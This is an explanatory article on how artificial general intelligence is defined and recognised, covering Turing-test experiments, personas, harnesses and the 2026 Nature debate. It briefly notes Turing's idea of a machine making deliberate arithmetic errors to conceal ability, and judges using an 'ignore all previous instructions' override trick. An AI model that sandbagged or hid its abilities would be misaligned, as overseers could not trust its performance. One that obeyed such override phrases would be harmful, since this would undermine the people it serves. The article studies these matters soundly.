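# Recognising artificial general intelligence: tests, thresholds and the effect of the interface

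## What is being recognised, and through what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad and as strong as a human's. The word "general" distinguishes it from a system that does a single job, such as a chess program. Beyond that, researchers and companies disagree about which abilities count, which humans should serve as the comparison and what evidence would settle the matter. People who have looked at the same systems therefore disagree about claims that AGI has arrived, including those of September 2026.

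Part of the disagreement comes from the software people use to access AI models. Almost everyone uses a model through a chat page, a phone app or a program that edits their files, and each of these can affect what the model gets done, how capable it looks, or both.

### History of the term

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud mainly wanted to warn about self-replicating factories that could produce weapons within hours, and discussed advanced AI as the technology that would automate this production. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes Gubrud's definition of AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that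 can reason with general knowledge in almost any operation that now needs a human mind. Gubrud did not require consciousness, only that a system could replace human brains in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle.

Few people noticed the phrase, and it was later invented again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The provisional title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, give 2001.

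The main rival term was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that all existing systems were "weak", and because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a different question, whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" also recalled the g factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. That association has been only partly helpful. In people, a high score in one area is some evidence of ability elsewhere, but AI systems are often far above the human level at some things and far below it at others, so the same inference is much weaker for them.

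Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, used the term for a field of research that aimed to engineer general intelligence in the short term. The term now mostly names a threshold, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes how the range of tasks required to meet it gradually narrowed. At first it included anything a person can do, such as making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics lagged, many in the field kept only the tasks a person does at a computer, and later only most of the economically valuable ones.

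### Four kinds of definition

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition usefully refers to something outside the laboratory, but "most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages, and the market value of a task tends to fall once a machine does it cheaply. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also define AGI by work, but they accept a system that only equals people at most such work, and they put less weight on autonomy. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which does not refer to work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 give AGI less prominence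 than the Charter did.

Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology to define their milestone as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. They list ten faculties, including memory, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), on which testers can compare a system's scores with those of a sample of people. A system can qualify without being put to work, and it need not reach its answers the way humans do. How these faculties relate to performance in daily life remains uncertain. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long tasks, for instance, but concede that researchers still have to demonstrate such links.

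Another approach makes learning the criterion. The computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills that nobody prepared it for, so a large stock of existing skills proves little. Chollet's 2019 test, ARC-AGI, whose latest version is ARC-AGI-3, presents a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. Science News reported a large improvement on the test by OpenAI's o3 model, at a cost that Chollet put at about $30 a puzzle in an economical setting and about $3,000 in an expensive one. That cost matters if intelligence is defined by efficiency, though not if only correct answers count.

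The oldest approach requires only that an observer cannot distinguish the machine's behaviour from a person's. In the standard example, Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to say which is which. Success depends on the judge's impression, so a change in presentation alone might make the machine pass or fail.

One system can satisfy some of these definitions and fail others. A program might do most office work because of its vast prior training but be slow to learn an unfamiliar game, or it might impress a judge but be unable to do office work. Sarma and colleagues collect figures that show how much forecasts depend on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also depends on firms putting the machines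 to work, it was 2116. Forecast dates have since moved much closer, but differing views of the technology do not easily explain a 69-year gap within one survey. Even under a single definition, rephrasing the question shifted estimates by ten to fifteen years. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

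Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no one-sentence definition can work. "Human-level" picks out no particular human and no particular set of tasks. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible if taken literally, because some problems, such as deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop, have no general method of solution. If the definer then narrows the class to problems that a machine can solve, the substance of the definition lies in the narrowing. Majumdar therefore treats AGI as a relation between an agent and a stated set of conditions. Anyone who makes the claim has to name a family of tasks, a distribution μ that gives the weight of each task, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B that covers computing power, memory, training examples, time and outside tools. The generality of an agent A is then its average performance over tasks τ drawn from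 that distribution:

$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\left[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\right]$$

Changing μ can change whether the same agent counts as AGI. If the agent's performance collapses on some tasks, giving those tasks slightly more weight can be enough to disqualify it. Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI without these details is undefined. That is stricter than ordinary speech, in which people call someone fit without listing the exercises. But the list is hard to improve on as a set of questions to ask about any announcement of AGI.

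### Capability and performance

Under any of these definitions, the evidence is performance, which is what a system did under the conditions of one test. The claim is usually about capability, which is what the system can do under suitable conditions. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky drew a closely related distinction between performance and competence, the knowledge that underlies behaviour. Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

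The examples from psychology are the easiest to follow. A native speaker of English may blurt out "swimmed" and still know the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, but their poor hand control hides this expectation.

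Subjects sometimes still fail when they are tested under better conditions. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might only be because of the shape of their throats. Researchers therefore brought up a chimpanzee called Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. His failure is much stronger evidence of a limit in chimpanzees' ability to learn language than a failure to speak would have been, because the shape of his throat could not explain it.

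Firestone finds both patterns in machines. Image-recognition networks of the 2010s confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", which looked like proof of an alien way of seeing. But the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels that did not include "none of these". When Firestone and Zhou imposed a similar restriction on people, the people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues found a difference that neither sharper human eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain. They trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, a task that people find trivial, and all nine stayed at or near chance.

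For language models, the relevant conditions include the wording of the request, any worked examples that come with it, the room for step-by-step reasoning and the available tools. Elicitation is the search for the combination of these under which a model does best, and a test done with little of it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Philosophers have long analysed abilities in terms of what would happen if someone tried, so that a woman can swim if trying would lead her to swim. Similarly, a model can do a task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. An attempt in this sense need not involve a will. A tester can often check for one without looking inside the model. If the model is attempting a sum, its answer should change when the numbers change but not when the sum is reworded. On this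 analysis, a lucky guess is not evidence of ability, because guessing is unreliable, and a refusal is not evidence of inability. A model trained to decline requests for malicious code may still be able to write it, as may a model whose output passes through a filter that blocks such code.

Memorised answers are the harder problem. Testers call a test contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data, because the model can then score well without the skill that the test is meant to measure. Science News gives the example of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that take professional mathematicians hours to solve. OpenAI's o3 answered more than a quarter of them, but OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the dataset while it was developing the model. The score may reflect real mathematical ability, but it is not enough to prove it. Burnell and colleagues therefore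 want private test questions and an independent audit.

Repeated success on an uncontaminated test establishes that a system has a capability, at least for tasks of that kind. Failure may show only that the test conditions were poor, so it is good evidence of inability only after testers have made a serious effort to vary those conditions.

### Model, harness, system and user interface

A language model by itself is a mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. Other software must turn the user's text into tokens, pick the next token from the scores, add it to the list and run the model again, so even a simple conversation involves more than the model. A harness is the software that runs a model on a task. It also sets the tools, the memory kept between steps and the format of inputs and outputs. A system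 is the model together with its harness, instructions and tools. The user interface is the part of the product that a person sees and uses.

Suppose a shop owner's small script for adding up the week's sales has stopped working. The owner can reach the same model in three ways.

| Route | What surrounds the model | What happens to the script |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The company's own instructions, its content filters and a record of the conversation | The owner pastes in the code, reads a suggested repair, tries it and reports the result |
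| Programmer's connection (an API) | Fewer extras; a programmer writes the instructions and connects any tools | A program sends the code and receives a repair as text, which nobody runs unless the programmer has arranged for it |
| Coding agent | A harness that opens files, runs commands and returns the results to the model | The system finds the script, edits it, runs it, reads the error message and tries again |

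If the first repair is wrong, the owner at the chat window may well give up, while the coding agent tries again. Someone who had seen only the chat might conclude that the model could not fix the script. The word "agent" has no settled meaning, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) show in *Defining AI Agents* by comparing two companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasises independent work on the user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and use of tools.

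When an agent succeeds, the credit may belong to the model or to the tools and software around it. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose its parts and users never use the model alone. They admit that, awkwardly, this makes a model seem more intelligent when somebody builds a better harness around it, even though the model itself has not changed. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical date tests memory if the system has no internet access, but tests searching if it does. At a minimum, they require that the people who supply the human baseline, the score used for comparison, get the same tools as the system.

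Comparing models fairly is also difficult. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on nine benchmarks through one standard harness. This removes a source of accidental differences, but the harness may suit some models better than others. Firestone makes the same point about animals. Researchers who study reward give rodents water and human adults money, because paying both in dollars would treat them equally but make the experiment useless. Which harness to use depends on the question. A common harness shows how models do under one set of conditions, while a harness tuned to each model comes closer to showing what each can do.

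### Two effects of an interface

An interface, in the broad sense of everything between the model and the person or task, can change what a system does. In ARC-AGI, for example, the format of the puzzles affects how well models solve them. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Science News that language models older than o3 could solve similar puzzles with high accuracy when the tester described the grids in text.

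An interface can also change a system's perceived capability, which is what an observer believes it can do, without changing its behaviour. For example, a company could save a hundred of a model's answers and present them to two groups. One group reads them as plain text, and the other hears them in a confident recorded voice with a human name attached. If the second group rates the system as more intelligent, the difference comes from the voice and the name, because both groups received the same answers.

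The shop owner's coding agent has both effects. Its tools let it complete repairs that would have stalled in the chat window. It also displays a running list of files opened and tests run, which may impress the owner even when the weekly total is wrong. An experimenter can measure the two effects separately. For the first, graders check the finished scripts without knowing whether they came from the agent or the chat window. For the second, viewers watch a recording of one finished session, some with the running list and some without it.

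In live use the separation is less clear, because people's beliefs affect what they ask for. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what AI agents could do and sometimes misunderstood when they had to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go in acting on it, a habit the researchers named "prompt gambling". A user who holds back a task for that reason doesn't find out whether the system could have done it.

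## The Turing test: judging intelligence from conversation

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion". *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced it with a game for three people. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before.

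Typing kept voices and bodies from affecting the result, because Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. The interrogator could ask about nearly anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, which the witness declines, a chess problem, and the sum 34957 + 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine playing the game would hide its ability at arithmetic by making mistakes on purpose, because perfect answers would give it away.

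Turing also saw that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him. Likewise, a machine might think, but too differently from a person to pass for one. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it would not matter if a machine could play the game well anyway. On this view, the test can provide evidence that a machine is intelligent, but very little evidence that it isn't.

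Turing's paper forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, and people often mistake this forecast for the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, treats the figure as separate from the criterion. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), the confusion led the organisers of an event for the 60th anniversary of Turing's death to use the 70% figure to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. Most recent experiments instead use a mark of 50%, the score expected from guessing.

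### ELIZA

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that gave an impression of understanding by following simple rules. ELIZA looks for a keyword in the user's sentence and applies a rule attached to that word. If someone types "I am unhappy", a rule can keep the last word and produce "How long have you been unhappy?" If no keyword matches, the program replies with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, who can turn statements back into questions without seeming ignorant. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Researchers now call the tendency to see a mind in such simple programs the ELIZA effect.

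ELIZA can fool some people even when they are looking for a machine. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2024), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported on a public online test in which ELIZA passed as human in 22% of games. GPT-3.5, a language model far more capable than ELIZA, passed in 20%, and real people passed in only 66%.

### The three-party experiment

Each judge in those games talked to one partner at a time. Jones and Bergen then ran a version closer to Turing's, in which the judge compares a person and a machine directly. They reported two studies in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) and added a third in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

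The first two studies had 284 participants: 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chats side by side on a screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app, and had up to five minutes to question both witnesses. The software limited each message to 300 characters and delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that fast replies would not reveal which witness it was. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages each.

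Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it recent news and the rules of the game. They told some versions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA served as a control, because if judges could not recognise even ELIZA as a machine, their failure to recognise a language model would not be evidence that the model seemed human.

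| Machine witness | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | Chosen by Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 did better than the real people it competed against, by a statistically significant margin in both groups. The usual pass criterion, no significant difference from 50%, is easier to meet when there are fewer games. Even the versions without a persona met it among the Prolific participants, in only about 70 games each. GPT-4.5's 73% does not depend on this weakness in the criterion. In the debate about AGI, Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, mentions the result alongside an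 argument in *Nature* by four of the university's academics that AGI already exists.

### The same model with different instructions

GPT-4.5 scored 36% without a persona and 73% with one. The persona was a description of a character, and it added nothing to the model's knowledge of mathematics, history or anything else that Turing's interrogator might have asked about. It did change what the model wrote, whereas some experiments keep the answers fixed and alter only their presentation. But it mostly changed the model's manner, and because that was enough to double the score, the test is a poor gauge of general ability.

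Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt does not undermine the pass. Every AI system needs some instructions, ELIZA included, and a language model with none would fail trivially by identifying itself as an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model, so that it needed no prompt. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass. GPT-4.5 failed without a persona because the prompt did not elicit its ability, and the same may be true of GPT-4o, which scored 21% but never received the persona in this experiment. In an earlier two-party test, judges took GPT-4o with a persona for a human 77% of the time. The argument gives less support to inferring intelligence from the pass, because Jones and Bergen chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models, so part of the skill was theirs. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5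 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

In a UC San Diego statement, Bergen said the models could appear human but had less "ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". A later model seems to have narrowed this gap. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a test they ran in Finnish in May 2026, for which they had GPT-5.2 write its own role. They described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The prompt called for incomplete sentences, small hesitations and occasional forgetfulness, and ruled out lists and "continual friendly validation". The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

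They had predicted that the model would fail, since Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Taken at face value, the result means that GPT-5.2 can work out how to seem human, at least when asked to. But 36 games are too few to establish that it is indistinguishable from a person, since the figures are also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong.

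### What the judges looked for

Turing imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but in the first two studies by Jones and Bergen, only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a casual phrase, and the flow of the conversation (23%), though many could give no reason beyond a feeling.

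Few of these reasons concern ability, and judges sometimes counted ability against a witness. Judges were among their most accurate when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something that "any AI should know". Some judges chose ELIZA because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. A program with almost no abilities can therefore gain votes by being unlike the polite assistants that people now associate with AI. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how closely a witness matches the judge's idea of a human, and how little it matches the judge's idea of a machine.

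The Finnish judges' mistakes show how quickly those ideas go out of date. In 23 rounds they cited colloquial language as a reason for their choice, always taking it as a sign of a human. They were right twice and wrong 15 times, because GPT-5.2 had usually written the colloquial answer. In earlier imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable clue. Judges who knew that current models write convincing slang would probably have done better against the same answers, so the pass partly reflects what this group believed about AI in 2026.

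### Longer games and better judges

Defenders of the test can reply that these were weak versions of it. Tricks of style may work for five minutes of small talk, but a skilled judge with plenty of time can keep changing the subject until only real ability will do. Research on people gives this some support. Segersven and Henttonen cite earlier imitation games in which even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. If imitation is that hard for them, a machine that manages it must have learned a good deal. Jones and Bergen add that a machine cannot win a three-party game merely by being plausible, since it has to seem more human than a real person does. Their own data weaken that point, because a judge who decides on style can still prefer the machine.

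The best evidence for the defence comes from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit. They also ran Turing's original game between a man and a woman, for the comparison he had asked for. Judges told the man from the woman in 16 of 37 games, about what guessing would give, but identified the language model, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37. These games lasted about 14 minutes on average, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that five-minute limits may explain why other researchers got positive results.

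Their own analysis does not support this, since the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the judge was right. The model and its instructions are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the prompt told it to use formal language, make frequent grammatical errors and keep its answers to two sentences at most. This style is very different from the relaxed slang that worked in San Diego. The experiment shows that one older system failed, but it gives little reason to expect later ones to fail.

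Jones and Bergen tested the time limit in their third study. They fixed each game at 15 minutes and recruited 205 new Prolific participants, who played 396 games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they gave the persona to GPT-5, which judges chose over the real person 59% of the time. ELIZA scored 17%. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the only language model tested at both lengths, scored 56%, down from 65% among Prolific participants in the shorter games, but this drop could be due to chance. Extra time may help judges a little, but tripling it did not let them reliably tell the human from GPT-5 or LLaMa.

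Studies with other formats had similar results. The Finnish games ran for 30 to 100 minutes, although each judge asked only about five questions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), the length of a group discussion made no significant difference to how well people could tell whether it was human or AI-written. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 models into mixed groups in which every participant was both judge and witness, and some models still passed for human. None of these studies tested conversations lasting days, which would make much heavier demands on memory and consistency.

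Better judges improve accuracy more than longer games do. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the first two San Diego studies. The human judges had been right in 55% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89%. The transcripts therefore contained enough information to tell most of the machines from the people, but the human judges missed it. Part of the automated judges' advantage may come from being newer than the models they judged, since their training data may have included text from those models.

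The two leading judges made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA every time, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the witness had a persona. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, so the persona hardly affected it, but it identified ELIZA correctly only 59% of the time. Both results are weak evidence about the witness's intelligence. GPTZero can catch a model even when all its answers are sensible, because its wording is slightly too predictable.

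The same problem affects adversarial questions. The San Diego judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore all previous ones. Odd reactions to these moves expose a machine, but a brilliant machine might react just as oddly. Questions about a topic that demands real competence are more informative. In an earlier test with rock climbers, Segersven and a colleague found that a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Even there, the model fell short in describing bodily experience, which many definitions of AGI do not require. Stricter judging makes the test harder to pass, but much of the added difficulty lies in seeming human, the unfairness Turing conceded in 1950.

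### Andrew Ng's alternative

The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a version of the test in which the judge can still choose what to test, but the machine no longer has to pass as human. His letter *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026) describes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which the subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. The judge sets several days of work that a remote employee might do, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls and receiving feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

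Ng mainly objects that the original test rewards the wrong skills. Programs in the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than they needed intelligence. Ng also distrusts ordinary benchmarks, because developers end up tuning their models to questions fixed in advance. A judge who invents the task on the day avoids both problems. Convincing slang would be little help to a program in most jobs, though in a call centre the customers' impressions are part of the work. The training period also lets the test measure learning as well as existing skill.

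Ng's proposal fits the definitions of AGI that are based on work, and it has the same difficulties. Ng leaves the choice of job to the judge and does not say how many different jobs a system must do or how much computing power it may use. These are among the details Majumdar would require before calling any claim of AGI meaningful. Handling calls well for a week would show that a system could do that job, which is more than a five-minute chat can show. To show generality, judges would have to repeat the test in many unrelated occupations, comparing the system with a skilled person in each. That would cost far more than the San Diego experiment, in which undergraduates took part for course credit.

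## The 2026 argument in Nature that human-level AI already exists

A month after Ng called for new evidence from a harder test, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that the existing evidence was enough to answer yes. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin is a computer scientist, and Leon Bergen is a linguist (not the Benjamin Bergen who co-wrote the San Diego Turing-test studies).

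An earlier essay in Noema, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, had made the same claim. It compared language models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now considered the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later ones far surpass it. The *Nature* article drew published letters and long discussions on philosophy blogs. Some critics denied that the machines have the abilities the article describes. Others denied that such abilities would amount to intelligence, so better performance alone could not satisfy them.

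### The steps of the argument

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, in many fields and with more than superficial skill.
2. It does not have to be perfect, master every field, work the way a human mind does or surpass humans.
3. People credit one another with general intelligence on the evidence of behaviour.
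4. Current language models supply behavioural evidence that is at least as strong.
5. By the same standard, then, current language models have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, and they don't rely on a single test. As Johnson describes it, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February 2026 they argued that the best models had reached the first two tiers. They also argued that general intelligence does not require the superhuman tier, since few humans reach it.

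The step from behaviour to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example. You know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and then someone tells you that they were out jogging together. You conclude that they have made up, because that explains the jogging better than anything else you can think of. The conclusion does not follow logically, and one more fact can undermine it. If you learn that they are former business partners with money matters to settle, the jogging may no longer be evidence about their friendship. Abduction also leads to a false conclusion if you have not thought of the true explanation.

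Some philosophers reason about other minds in the same way. Nobody can observe another person's intelligence directly, but it best explains the person's sensible answers. Chen and colleagues want to extend this reasoning to machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the article with comments from philosophers, quotes their remark that with other humans "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads".

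### Defining intelligence by examples

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the argument fails because of how it defines intelligence. Feser objects that if "cognitive" tasks are the ones that require intelligence, the definition is circular. The definition also treats a chess program as a narrow kind of intelligence, which anyone who regards chess programs as mere mimics would reject. Feser compares Chen and colleagues to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal to prove that a find is not pyrite. On Feser's account, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one to the next. Skill at mathematics or language follows from that capacity but is distinct from it.

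Chen and colleagues argue from clear cases rather than from an account of what intelligence is. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. This method is legitimate, since people could tell gold from pyrite by weight and hardness long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. But those tests worked because weight and hardness depend on what a material is made of, and Feser denies that a computer's behaviour depends on intelligence in the same way.

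In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a letter they published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that the definition lowers the standard for AGI. They say that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar environments, and that later writers diluted it into high benchmark scores or economically useful work. But the history is less clear than they suggest, since Gubrud's 1997 definition already depended on whether a machine could replace human minds in practical operations. Their stronger point is that success on known tasks does not guarantee success on new ones.

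The blog post *Turing cycles* questions whether "human-level intelligence" is a single thing. It treats the phrase as covering a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. That is a fair description of systems with such uneven abilities, and it means the article's conclusion depends heavily on the words "almost all" in the definition.

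### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, argued that a machine could meet the definition and still have no intelligence at all, because a large enough look-up table could produce the same behaviour. Ned Block was the first to develop this objection thoroughly, in 1981.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block first revises the Turing test to remove the human judge, who can be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, or prejudiced against a machine with an odd style. Block then considers the view that conversational intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to anything anyone might say. The thought experiment describes a machine that has this capacity and nothing else.

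In one thought experiment, programmers go through every typed conversation that could fit into one hour and keep those in which the machine's lines read like those of an ordinary, sensible person. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with all three lines so far, types the line after that, and continues in this way until the hour is up. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge types, but it only searches a list, and the programmers did all the thinking.

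Nobody could build this machine. On a keyboard with 30 keys, a single remark of 100 characters can take

$$30^{100} \approx 5 \times 10^{147}$$

different forms, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Most of those remarks are gibberish, but a judge may type gibberish, as some did in San Diego. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example makes a conceptual point: if the behaviour can exist without the intelligence, they are not the same thing.

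This objection succeeds against defining intelligence by behaviour. It is weaker against using behaviour as evidence, because behaviour can be good evidence of intelligence even if an unintelligent system could produce it. The size of the table matters here. No real machine can store an answer to everything, so one that copes with almost anything must construct many of its answers from something more general than a list. Maudlin replies that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But he assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

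Block also accepts that a mind can be intelligent without processing information as ours does. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. Block writes that denying them intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". So a critic of AI who relies on Block has to show that a language model works more like the table than like a Martian. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, rejects even the conclusion about the table, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, reveals its lack of intelligence.

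Quattrociocchi and colleagues give a real example of similar behaviour with different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, even among pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that pigeons can reason about people as we do. But further behavioural tests would soon reveal the difference, so the example supports wider testing more than it supports examining a system's internal workings.

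### Whether the mechanism matters

Maudlin also objects, without relying on an imaginary machine, that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including what we know about how the behaviour came about. Shoppers who recognise fruit at a glance are usually right, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people had been making imitation fruit. Similarly, when we judge exam answers, we should consider that a person sitting the exam has a human brain and no phone, and that engineers built a language model from enormous quantities of human writing.

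Probability theory makes the point precisely. Let $I$ mean that a system is intelligent, $B$ the behaviour we observe and $K$ everything else we know about the system. Then

$$\frac{P(I \mid B,K)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B,K)} = \frac{P(B \mid I,K)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I,K)} \times \frac{P(I \mid K)}{P(\text{not } I \mid K)}$$

The last fraction is the odds of intelligence before we see the behaviour. The fraction before it measures how much more likely the behaviour is with intelligence than without. That number is very large for the person in the exam room, because hardly anything except intelligence would produce the right answers. It is smaller for a model, because the questions and their answers may have been in its training data. The same exam paper can therefore be strong evidence of intelligence in a person and weak evidence of it in a machine, without any bias against machines.

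This also weakens the remark by Chen and colleagues that we accept people as generally intelligent on "much weaker evidence" than current models provide. A single good performance is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a model, because models' abilities are more uneven. Maudlin's objection does not prove that models lack general intelligence, but it is a reason to look for behaviour that copying could not produce.

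The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci draws a stronger conclusion in another letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), arguing that only the human mind is a black box. Nobody fully understands how it works, so we have no competing explanation of what people do. We do have one for language models, which is that engineers optimised them statistically to predict the next token. To establish that a model is intelligent, a researcher would have to show that this mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci's fuller statement in Italian, adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle.

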